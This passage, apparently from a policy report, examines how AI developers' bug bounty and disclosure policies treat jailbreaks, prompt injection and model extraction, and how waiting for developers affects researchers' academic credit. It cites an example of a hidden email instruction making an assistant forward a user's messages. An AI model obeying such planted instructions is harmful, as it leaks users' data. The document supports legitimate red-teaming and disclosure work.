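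To find each company's reporting policy, the researchers checked bug bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list a security contact, search engines and the company's own site. They found 168 policies, and no reporting channel for the other 96 companies. They sorted the text of each policy under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Forty-eight policies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers split the relevant passages into 422 pieces for closer coding. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 pieces and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), and one of them coded the rest.

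They divided the companies into three groups:

- 46 companies (17%) specify which AI flaws they accept, or direct reports about AI to a separate channel.
- 115 companies (44%) accept reports but do not mention AI.
- 103 companies (39%) refuse reports about AI or have no channel.

Only seven companies in the third group refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many may be young companies that have not set one up. Companies in the second group may accept AI reports in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI. The counts are slightly inconsistent, since the 46 companies and the seven that refuse add up to 53, not 48, but the difference is too small to affect the overall result.

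Researchers who attack a large company's own model can usually find a reporting channel, because only 8% of model providers had none. They often won't find one for a data science platform, since 68% of the companies that run them had no channel.

A company with a reporting channel may still reject reports of jailbreaks. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted them. Prompt injection was accepted in 10 of 14 mentions, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its secrets, in nine of 10. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

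Companies were most willing to accept AI flaws that they described by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data. If an attack has such an effect, the report should therefore state it first. "A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant forward the user's messages" is more likely to qualify than "we jailbroke the assistant", even if both are true.

### How far policies lag behind research and incidents

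The Edinburgh researchers also compared the dates of policy changes with those of published research and real incidents. They used archived copies of the policies, papers from four security conferences, and 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

The delay varied widely by type of attack. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. For prompt injection, the delay was about a year. Researchers were studying related attacks on language models in 2019, and Asana, which makes project management software, added prompt injection to its policy in 2020. Policies then changed quickly, with 2023 and 2024 accounting for 70% of the AI mentions in policies, compared with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents.

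Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on news stories, which cover visible harms more often than flaws that a company fixes quietly.

These dates show when companies changed their written terms, but the companies may have started accepting reports earlier. Even so, a developer's policy is unlikely to mention a new kind of attack, and that is a poor reason not to report it.

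### Terms at four large developers

OpenAI has several channels with different terms. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, offering rewards for attacks in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy the company can act on. In an undated version of its main bounty rules, apparently older than the safety programme, OpenAI directs jailbreak reports to a separate form and offers no money for them. It may occasionally reward academic research on model safety, and gives an address for submitting papers.

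Under its policy on official vulnerability identifiers, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to credit the reporter on request. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI generally does not issue identifiers for flaws on its own servers. A researcher who attacks ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to get an identifier that could strengthen a paper in peer review.

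Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models from the formal scope, but the company welcomes jailbreak reports by email. It promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days and, with the finder's permission, to name the finder in any public statement it chooses to make. Rivasseau wrote to the same address about the cipher attack and received no meaningful feedback, so the promise evidently does not always hold for jailbreaks. A copy of the policy that Anthropic (2026) kept on the bounty platform HackerOne gave a different address for jailbreak reports. In May, Anthropic closed the unpaid programme there and moved security reports to a new bounty programme.

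Google's terms depend on the type of attack. Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognised four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its AI bounty programme, sending reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Microsoft had made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other company in the Edinburgh sample, mostly to rewards. It publishes a table of severity ratings for AI flaws, which helps authors predict how staff will rate a report. Authors reporting to either company should also check the particular programme's publication terms before submitting.

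### Clauses that delay publication

Under its older bounty rules, OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorises release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Because this is only a target, a researcher who has heard nothing after 90 days still needs authorisation. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI asks people who find a flaw not to publicise it while staff are working on a fix, and offers to agree a timetable afterwards. The policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take. These rules may explain why the researchers who reported the fine-tuning attack to OpenAI as a security bug obtained permission before publishing.

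Anthropic similarly asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until they have received written notice from the company. In the same clause, it notes that it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic gives notice promptly. If it does not reply, a researcher who follows the request would have to keep waiting, even though the note suggests that she may publish.

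Both companies' terms are harder to interpret for jailbreaks. The publication clauses refer to vulnerabilities, but the companies exclude jailbreaks from the formal scope. An author who finds a jailbreak could reasonably argue that the clauses don't apply to her, but that would weaken her claim to the policy's benefits. NeurIPS tells authors to follow the system owner's procedure, so the uncertainty affects them too.

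Policies often lack publication terms. In the Edinburgh study, only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the rest.

### When the bounty rules out the paper

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), although Anthropic already ran an invitation-only programme. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that year, and later raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000.

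Both current programmes concern biological threats. Participants must use a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests, to obtain answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers must apply and, once accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has already resolved, without its express consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) extended its confidentiality agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

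Suppose the student's jailbreak is universal and she joins Anthropic's programme. She submits the attack in March, is paid in April and learns in June that the company has blocked it. Ordinary coordinated disclosure would now let her publish, but under the agreement she still needs Anthropic's consent, which the company does not promise to give by any date. She might not be able to submit the paper to a conference either, because the reviewers are outside the programme.

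Publishing first could cost her the bounty instead. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and has discretion over which ones qualify, so it might reject an attack that anyone can read in a preprint. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI reserved the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and someone who copied the attack from the student's preprint could have claimed it first. Unless the company agrees to a paper, she may have to choose between the bounty and publishing.

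A researcher who has permission to describe an attack might still have trouble documenting her contact with the company, which the ACL requires and USENIX expected in 2026. A participant in the GPT-5.5 round would have needed OpenAI's consent to include those communications.

The agreement could also delay notice to other companies. Anthropic's general policy encourages finders to report separately to every affected developer and promises never to restrict disclosures about other services. But the bounty terms forbid participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities" outside the programme. Before she signs, the student should ask Anthropic in writing which rule applies if the same prompt works on a competitor's chatbot.

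These programmes have good reasons for secrecy. A working method for extracting detailed biological information could do great harm, and participants see confidential test questions and sometimes unreleased safeguards. These reasons justify withholding the prompts and answers, perhaps permanently, but they are weaker reasons for withholding a general account of a flaw that the company has fixed. The restriction is also one-sided, because Anthropic may publish the data that participants submit.

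Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published their method without the working strings, which shows that a more open arrangement is possible. A doctoral student has less bargaining power than a government institute, but before she joins a paid program, she can still ask the company for written consent to publish a paper by a set date. If the company refuses, she can report the attack through the ordinary channel and give up the payment.

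| Channel | Jailbreaks | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model behaviour form | Accepted as reports | None, with rare exceptions for academic research | Bounty rules require authorisation for vulnerabilities; unclear for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, email | Accepted as reports | None promised | Finder should await written notice of vulnerabilities; unclear for jailbreaks |
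| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Novel, universal jailbreaks on biology questions | Up to $35,000 | Only with express consent, even after a fix |

### Legal protection

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. It matters to jailbreak researchers because their experiments may breach a chatbot's terms of service. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not.

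OpenAI explicitly extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though it does not normally pay for the results. Anthropic protects good-faith research that complies with its policy, but the policy does not cover adversarial testing of models. A researcher could argue that Anthropic's invitation to report jailbreaks implies permission to look for them, but it would be safer to ask first, using the address the company provides for such questions.

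In both cases, the protection depends on following the company's rules, including any on publication. A researcher who reports a security flaw to OpenAI, waits the 30 days that the ACL requires, and then publishes without the company's authorisation has met the conference's requirement but may have lost the safe harbour. OpenAI might well take no action, but a student without a lawyer may not want to take the risk.

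A company can waive only its own claims, so it cannot prevent a lawsuit by another firm or a criminal prosecution. This limit is especially serious when an attack produces sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave guidance on such cases. Their own form begins with a question about this material and directs the user to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a normal report.

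### Finders with their own deadlines

Some finders announce a deadline in advance instead of waiting for the developer to set one. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, gives developers 60 days before it publishes, under its *Responsible disclosure policy*. It may add 30 days in special circumstances, for example if the developer has stayed in touch and is about to release a fix. If a developer does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats it as unresponsive and publishes after 45 days. HiddenLayer may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw.

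These periods fit within the 45 to 90 days that IEEE S&P recommended. But HiddenLayer counts its 60 days from when it discovers a flaw or receives a report of one, so a developer notified a week later has only 53 days. An author who adopted the policy could avoid shortening the developer's time by counting from the day she notified the developer.

The student has waited two weeks for an answer. Under HiddenLayer's rule, she would wait one more day, classify the developer as unresponsive and publish on day 45 without needing permission. If she had included that date in her first message, the developer would have known it from the start. But HiddenLayer wrote its policy for software vulnerabilities, and its staff have more experience of disputes with companies than she does. If she wants to keep the developer's safe harbour, she also has to make her deadline fit the developer's rules.

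HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its products to give it at least 90 days' notice before they tell anyone else, which is stricter than the terms it sets for itself when it reports flaws to others. OpenAI has a similar double standard. It asks people who report flaws to it to wait for authorisation before disclosing them, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers the flaws it reports to others, sets no strict timetable and allows it in some circumstances to make a flaw public without the other company's consent. Researchers negotiating with either company can fairly point to the terms it sets for its own reports.

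### Sending one report to many developers

FLARE-AI, the reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, would mainly help researchers who do not know where to send a report or must notify several companies. It includes a directory of 15 reporting systems, which users can sort by type of organisation and type of flaw. Three yes-or-no questions determine which further questions appear on the form. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can complete about 30. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the affected models, and the researcher chooses among them.

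Sending the reports together would let every company's notice period start on the same day, so a late report to one company would not hold up the paper. The form can also produce a downloadable report without storing it on a server, which reduces the risk of unrepaired flaws being collected in one place.

The researchers tested early versions of the form with people who had found real flaws, and fixed some problems, such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form cannot make a company reply to researchers, accept reports of jailbreaks or relax its publication terms.

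### Consulting developers before a joint release

Researchers who show that known jailbreaks still work on many models may not think of their results as something to report, and the ACL's 30-day rule does not cover such results. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, addresses this by consulting industry partners and other interested parties in a structured process before releasing results, and their advice informs what it publishes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested known types of attack on eight openly downloadable models and found that the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19% under attack.

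Such a consultation would let developers learn about known attacks that still work on their models, without anyone having to claim a new vulnerability. It also suits flaws that no single patch can remove, because the participants can discuss how much detail to publish instead of waiting for a complete repair. MLCommons withholds the exact prompts, templates and code from publication but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them.

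This approach is easier for a consortium than for a student, since people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the benchmark. Their involvement gives MLCommons contacts that outsiders lack, but it also gives companies with products in the field some influence over what becomes public. An independent group could limit that influence by fixing the release date before the consultation starts and publishing any objections it receives.

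## Academic credit and the cost of waiting

An author who promises a developer 90 days may find on day 60 that another group has posted the same attack. She is then no longer the first to publish, and perhaps loses some citations and a place at a good conference. How much she risks by waiting depends on how likely another group is to publish first and how much credit the second paper still gets. Ryan Hill, an economist who has studied both questions, explains in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that scientists need others to recognise their discoveries as new before they can turn credit into a university salary. His measurements come from structural biology, and the evidence from AI security is much less direct.

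### Counts of attack and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards people more for finding weaknesses than for repairing them. As evidence, Zhang counts the works cited in 16 review papers, most of them from IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. A cited work counted as an attack paper if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence paper if it mainly prevented, detected, reduced or ruled out such attacks. Without duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

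The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of attacks on image classifiers and similar models cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while another, on provable defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio across all 16 reviews is 1.40. Leaving out only the first review would lower it to 1.10, and leaving out only the second would raise it to 1.92.

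Zhang also examined a second group of surveys, on topics such as deepfakes and language models, and found an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper. This figure is the average of 15 ratios, so surveys with very few defence papers have a large effect on it. It also omits a survey for which the appendix lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys with both counts gives 1.45 attack papers for each defence paper.

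The balance also differs between fields. Among the cited papers from security conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by 189 to 90. Those from AI conferences included 332 attacks and 297 defences, though NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks.

Zhang infers how attack and defence papers are rewarded from the number of each and from how researchers judge them, without data on acceptance rates, citations or careers. It is plausible that an attack paper can succeed by making one version of one model fail, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. But this could also mean that attack papers are easier to produce, even if reviewers treat both kinds equally. Companies also keep many of their defences private, which could reduce the number of defence papers. Finding out whether reviewers favour attacks would require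 knowing how many papers of each kind they rejected.

The counts also provide no evidence about disclosure, which Zhang did not examine. Researchers can value attacks highly and still expect authors to warn developers, as the leading security conferences do. But Zhang does argue that each new model gives everyone a new target at the same time, so several groups may well find the same attack within weeks of each other. That matters to an author deciding whether to wait.

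### Scooped projects in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to scientists whose rivals publish the same discovery first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it hidden until the paper comes out. The archive therefore includes cases where teams independently finished the same work before either result was public. It also includes completed projects that were never published, which would be missing from a database of papers.

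The economists found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They compared the winner of each race with the team or teams that came second.

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of being scooped |
|---|---|---|
| Published at all | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in a top-10 journal | 32% | 6.2 percentage points lower |
| Citations in the first five years | 29 on average | 21% fewer |
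| Among the most cited 10% of papers | 15% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

If two papers share their citations in these proportions, the winner gets 56% and the loser 44%. The 21% estimate is uncertain, and its standard error implies a range of about 12% to 30%. Winners came somewhat more often from top-50 universities, so winning was not entirely luck. But adjusting for differences like this only reduced the estimated loss from about 25% to 21%, so they probably do not explain most of it.

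Most of the loss came from publishing in a less prominent journal. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after the economists accounted for the journals. The loss was also larger when the delay was longer, rising from zero for papers released within a month of each other to about 50% for an eight-month delay. Some of that increase may be because weaker or more troubled projects took longer to come out.

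Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other papers over the next five years. The loss was 34% for those who had first published no more than seven years before the race, and 16% for more experienced scientists. Doctoral students therefore have more reason than their supervisors to worry about being scooped.

Scientists still tend to overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. In the archive, the actual rate was 3%, or 8% for projects more like the one in the survey question. The biologists expected to lose 59% of the winner's citations, compared with 21% in the data. Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and those who worried most about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

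### From proteins to jailbreaks

These races closely resemble a notice period in that both teams had finished their work and only the timing of publication was unsettled. But an author who is waiting for a developer can usually publish the next day if she has to, whereas most of the biologists had to wait for a journal.

The 21% figure is unlikely to carry over to machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it may add little. A second jailbreak for the same chatbot may still use a new method, which would make the loss smaller. But preprints could make the loss larger. In the survey, 80% of the biologists rarely or never shared results before journal publication. Machine learning researchers often post preprints, so they can be scooped much earlier, and readers may already be citing the first preprint when the second appears.

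Credit also depends on how well known the rival is. In the protein data, when a well-known laboratory beat a lesser-known one, the winner received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the lesser-known laboratory won, it received 46%. If readers of attack papers behave similarly, a student who loses to a famous company's researchers could get less credit than the average suggests, but she might not get most of the credit even if she released her preprint first.

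Authors who are scooped while still running experiments can also change the paper. Biologists who were scooped after collecting their data but before uploading a structure spent 1.4 years longer on the project than those scooped later. They often added more structures and wrote more about what the protein does, but still received 28% fewer citations than those who beat them. If a rival published the student's main result first, she could add more models or a test of defences, though she would not want to spend an extra year on it.

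An author who publishes an attack second would probably lose some credit but not all of it, and would probably lose more with a longer delay. Estimating the size of the loss would require data on machine learning papers.

### Rules on concurrent work

In the protein data, journals accounted for most of the lost citations. Machine learning conferences try to prevent a similar loss by telling reviewers how to treat work that appeared shortly before the deadline, which ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* calls concurrent research.

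| Conference | Rival work covered | What the author still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Anything that appeared online after 1 March, 66 days before the paper deadline | Cite and discuss it, and compare results where feasible |
| ICML | Anything made public less than two months before the paper deadline | Nothing, though discussion is welcome |
| ICLR 2026 | Peer-reviewed papers published on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline, and papers available only on arXiv | No comparison required |

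ICLR has the most lenient rule on preprints, because it excuses authors for not knowing about work that has not been peer reviewed. That excuse is less convincing if the student has read her rival's preprint and it contains the same jailbreak. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike, lets the area chair settle disputed dates, and counts any paper that influenced the submission as earlier work, however recent it is.

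These rules count back from the submission deadline, regardless of when the author notified a developer. At NeurIPS 2026, a rival's preprint from 15 February could therefore count against the student's paper, even if she was holding back her own work for a developer. The protection also applies to only one submission. If NeurIPS rejects her paper and she resubmits in 2027, a rival preprint from March 2026 will count as earlier work.

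She can reduce this risk by submitting to a conference that keeps submissions confidential during the notice period. The protein data offer some support for submitting early. Of the scooped papers that still appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's result came out. The economists could not see which papers those journals rejected, so this evidence is only suggestive.

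Reviewers can follow a rule on concurrent work, but readers can cite whichever paper they saw first. A confidential submission therefore helps protect the student's place at the conference, but not her claim to have published first. ICLR gives her a public date without a separate preprint, but that date also ends the notice period. For papers under review for 2027, ICLR says OpenReview will supply a citation entry with the title, year and web address, but will omit the authors' names until the review period ends.

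A dated report to the developer may also help the student show that she had the attack before the rival's paper appeared. This could matter at NeurIPS, which looks more closely at submissions that are very similar to concurrent work, in case one group has copied another. She would have to use the report without revealing her name to the reviewers.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that a rival will publish the student's attack first. The 2% is an assumption and does not come from data on attack papers. The chance that this happens within *w* weeks is 1 − 0.98^*w*, which is 23% for 13 weeks (about 90 days) and 11% for six weeks (slightly less than 45 days).

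The expected loss of credit from waiting is this risk multiplied by the share of credit she would lose if it happened. The table uses three values for that share: the 21% average loss from the protein data, the loss of about 50% after an eight-month delay, and an extreme case in which the second paper gets no credit. It also shows what happens if she notifies the developer on the day she discovers the attack and then spends seven weeks writing the paper.

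| Notice period and start | Extra wait | Chance that a rival is first | Expected loss at 21% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks, from when the paper is ready | 13 weeks | 23% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 23% |
| 6 weeks, from when the paper is ready | 6 weeks | 11% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 11% |
| 13 weeks, from discovery | 6 weeks | 11% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 11% |
| 6 weeks, from discovery | None | No added risk | None | None | None |

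If the student notifies the developer on discovery, she halves the added risk of a rival publishing first during a 13-week waiting period, and a six-week period adds no risk. A rival could still publish first during the seven weeks she spends writing, with a probability of about 13%, but she would run that risk even if she told nobody.

The assumed risk of 2% a week is probably too high for most fields. In the protein data, about 3% of projects were scooped in the two to six months between upload and release. If the typical wait was four months, that is less than 0.2% a week, or about 2% over 13 weeks. The biologists had expected 27%, or about 1.8% a week, which is close to the assumed rate. The risk may be higher for attacks on popular chatbots. The two independent versions of the model-stealing attack were published a week apart, so close races do occur, but one case is not enough to estimate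 a rate.

The calculation probably also overstates the loss when a rival does publish. Once the same working attack is public, the student can post her finished paper the next day, so the two papers would be only days apart. The protein data showed no citation penalty for papers released within a month of each other, although the economists left out races with less than two weeks between releases. The student should tell the developer in her first message that she will publish immediately if the attack becomes public. She should also check that this does not conflict with a bounty agreement or the ACL's 30-day minimum.

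The risk may feel larger than an expected loss of 5% to a student with one paper and a year left on her contract. She doesn't have dozens of other projects to offset a bad result, and missing a conference could delay her degree or a job application. Supervisors and hiring committees could help by giving credit for work that a student held back to warn a developer.

### What notice can earn

Waiting can also improve the paper. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models scientists as weighing the benefit of more work on a project against the risk that someone else will publish first. In data on protein structures, Hill and Stein found that more promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality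 structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. This is evidence that racing can damage research, but a notice period will improve an attack paper only if the researchers use the time, for instance to repeat the experiments or test a defence.

Confirmation from a developer would be particularly valuable for an attack paper. Zhang cites reviews which found that academic attacks often rely on favourable conditions or weak evaluation. In one example, researchers reconstructed private training data most successfully when the model had processed only one item at a time, which is unusual in practice. A developer can answer such doubts by reproducing the attack on its own product, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Reviewers would probably give such a confirmation some weight, but the case does not show how much. If the developer cannot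 reproduce the attack, it is better for the author to learn this before publication.

Authors who notify the developer also have more choice of where to publish. They can submit to a security conference without having to explain why they gave no notice, and if they wait 30 days before posting the paper, they can still submit to the ACL conferences. The conferences' rules do not show how many otherwise acceptable papers are rejected because their authors gave no notice.

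A bounty is easier to value than academic credit because the company states the maximum payment. A researcher can earn both only if the company allows publication, as OpenAI did with the fine-tuning attack.

Reputation and future access are the least certain benefits. The protein data show that established laboratories get more credit for the same discovery, but not whether people reward researchers for treating companies fairly. A developer might give a considerate researcher early access to its next model or an account exempt from automatic bans. The AI Security Institute had such accounts before it reported its attack, so its case is not evidence that giving notice earns access. Hoping for access may also make authors reluctant to publish results that embarrass the company. If a developer offers the student access while her paper is under discussion, she should disclose the offer in the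 paper.

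## What authors, reviewers and chairs say in interviews

The security researchers in two recent interview studies consider it an ordinary part of their work to notify the people responsible for a flaw. They disagree more about how conferences should enforce this practice. Neither team of interviewers asked whether a deadline or a rival had ever led someone to shorten or skip a notice period, so the interviews cannot show how often the fear of being scooped affects that decision.

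### The people interviewed

Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who also made the count of 1,154 papers, interviewed 24 researchers, including reviewers, ethics committee members and programme chairs. They recruited from lists of programme committee members and through their own professional contacts, looking for variety in subject, seniority and country. Everyone who accepted worked in the United States, Europe or Japan, and researchers invited from places such as India, Hong Kong and Qatar did not reply. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. Two researchers coded six interviews by topic and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them then coded the rest.

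Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between late April 2025 and early January 2026. The interviews lasted 71 minutes on average. All the senior researchers had chaired a programme committee, an ethics committee or a conference track. The team invited some chairs who had changed a conference's ethics procedures and some who had not. To find junior researchers, they sorted the papers from the four leading conferences in 2025 by field, drew one at random from each field, and invited its first author or, failing that, the first doctoral student on the paper. Two people coded all 20 transcripts and agreed on about 94% of the codes they had fixed in advance.

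Both teams include people who help run the procedures they asked about. Tadayoshi Kohno, of the first team, had a chairing role on the USENIX Security ethics committees for 2025 and 2026, and Ben Stock, of the second, co-chaired the 2026 symposium. Interviewees who hoped to publish at USENIX Security may have softened their criticism. Both teams had junior researchers conduct the interviews, which probably made interviewees more candid, and some answers were blunt.

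### Telling the people responsible

Researchers who look for vulnerabilities told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that disclosure was part of research ethics, and one described working out a fix with the system's maintainers. Some authors keep a disclosure section in their standard paper template. One researcher found the community's practice for giving notice fairly straightforward, but another said it can be hard to tell which software library contains the flaw, who is responsible for it and how to email them, let alone to reach them within an acceptable time.

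The senior and junior researchers in the other study agreed that coordinated disclosure is crucial, and one thought it was probably the area of research ethics in which the field had most experience. They considered written guidelines especially useful for newcomers, because senior members of a research group often help with disclosure. If machine learning authors do notify developers less reliably, a lack of such help may be part of the reason, since a doctoral student whose supervisor has never reported a flaw has nobody nearby to ask.

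Some interviewees wanted to be able to depart from the usual timetable. They mentioned companies that had broken embargoes and hardware makers whose products take a long time to develop. Authors may want to give less time or less detail to a company that has broken an embargo, while a chip maker may need far more than 90 days. Conferences could allow for both by setting a normal period and asking authors to explain any departure from it, as IEEE S&P and USENIX already do in different ways.

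Authors can often fix a missing disclosure during review, but one ethics committee chair would reject a paper for it if the call for papers had clearly required disclosure. Reviewers often found that papers lacked information about disclosure, so authors presumably added some of the published disclosure statements only because a reviewer asked for them.

One researcher studied companies' questionable marketing claims but decided not to publish the findings. The findings were true, but the researcher was unsure whether it was ethical to damage the companies' business. If researchers who discover attacks reasoned this way, a developer could escape scrutiny without asking anyone to stay silent. The conference rules are meant to protect people from attacks, which is a much stronger reason to hold back a paper than sparing a company embarrassment.

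### Deadlines and the pressure to publish

The interview guides contain no questions about competition or submission deadlines. Sri Ramulu and colleagues asked whether people had struggled with ethical questions or dropped ideas because of them. Their coding scheme included effects on researchers' careers, but they do not report how waiting for a company affected anyone's career. Hantke and colleagues asked how important ethics is compared with novelty, and what should happen to an unethical paper that makes a great contribution. An author who had rushed to publish an attack would have had little reason to mention it unprompted, so the lack of such accounts is weak evidence that rushing is rare.

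Interviewees came closest to discussing academic credit when they talked about papers that a conference rejects on ethical grounds, which researchers may then publish elsewhere. Two interviewees largely dismissed this worry, saying that such papers have little impact and don't count when universities tally publications. That may be true of credit, but it is a poor argument about attack papers, because a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker in a rejected preprint as in the proceedings.

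Researchers who study people already face long waits. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that an institutional review board commonly takes about three months to reply, roughly as long as a 90-day notice period. Researchers complain about the delay but plan around it. The comparison is imperfect because a review board delays a study before there are any results, while researchers who have found an attack already have a result that someone else might publish while they wait.

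### Reviewers who disagree

A reviewer sees only what the authors have written. One interviewee thought it was impossible to tell whether research had been done ethically, only whether the authors had addressed the issues on paper. Another said that authors who cannot clearly explain why their work was ethical have an ethical problem for that reason alone. An author who warned three companies but mentions it only briefly could therefore fare worse in review than one who warned nobody but argues the case well.

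Reviewers also bring different assumptions. One researcher complained that some colleagues insist ethics is clear-cut, yet would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall and accept one on China's national internet filter. An American reviewer misjudged another researcher's study by assuming that students at that researcher's university shared rooms. Similar disagreements could easily arise over jailbreaks, for instance if a reviewer thought a foreign developer deserved less notice than a domestic one.

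Most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed would reject even highly impressive results if the authors had obtained them unethically. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publication lets many people work on a defence. In the other study, one reviewer wanted instant rejection for any serious concern, while another thought it was almost always too late to prevent the harm by the time a paper reached review. Reviewers may still be able to prevent harm from an attack paper that is confidential, because much of the possible harm comes from publication itself.

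### What the rules are for

Hantke and colleagues sorted the answers to this question into four aims: preventing harm to the outside world, shaping the research community's norms, guiding individual authors and reviewers, and protecting the field's reputation. Most interviewees named several. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned the community or its members, often saying that the rules should make authors think. The other two spoke only of preventing harm and avoiding legal liability, and both doubted that conferences needed to do much more.

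These aims lead to different judgements of an author who has told no one about an attack. If the rules exist to protect users, the reviewer should ask whether telling the developer would still help and, if so, have the author do it before publication. If they exist to make authors think, a careful explanation of why notice was pointless may be enough. Conferences rarely tell reviewers which aim comes first, which may be one reason their decisions are inconsistent.

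### Compulsory ethics sections

More than half of the interviewees in the same study said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. The main argument for requiring one from everyone is that the worst problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. This argument applies to machine learning researchers who are new to disclosure. If the section were compulsory, someone who had thought of a jailbreak purely as a test result would at least have to consider whether it raised ethical issues.

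But one programme chair said of the USENIX requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because the conference had rejected papers without review for breaking it. Six people thought some work, such as cryptographic theory or analysing code on one's own computer, did not need a detailed discussion. A researcher in the other study feared that compulsory sections would become boilerplate.

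A senior interviewee compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Authors may likewise do the minimum, for instance by having a language model write the ethics section. Two junior researchers admitted to copying wording from other papers or using language models for the text, which is some evidence that this has begun. Two people are too few to show how common the practice is, but their admissions are credible because neither had much to gain by making them.

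Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one NeurIPS uses. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory with clearly defined exceptions, and suggest that authors use the four steps of the USENIX stakeholder analysis to check whether they qualify for one. For attack papers, the date on which the authors wrote to the company would be more useful than more prose, because a language model can produce a fluent paragraph about responsible disclosure but cannot supply that date.

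### Reactions to proposed changes

Hantke and colleagues also asked the 20 interviewees to rate possible changes from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and to ignore whether the changes were feasible.

| Proposal | Average | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ethics experts on committees | 4.60 | Different vocabulary; more coordination |
| Guidance for particular research methods | 4.60 | Authors may only skim it |
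| Mentoring for new committee members | 4.25 | Takes up mentors' time |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 | Reviewers are overworked; the indifferent will rush through it |
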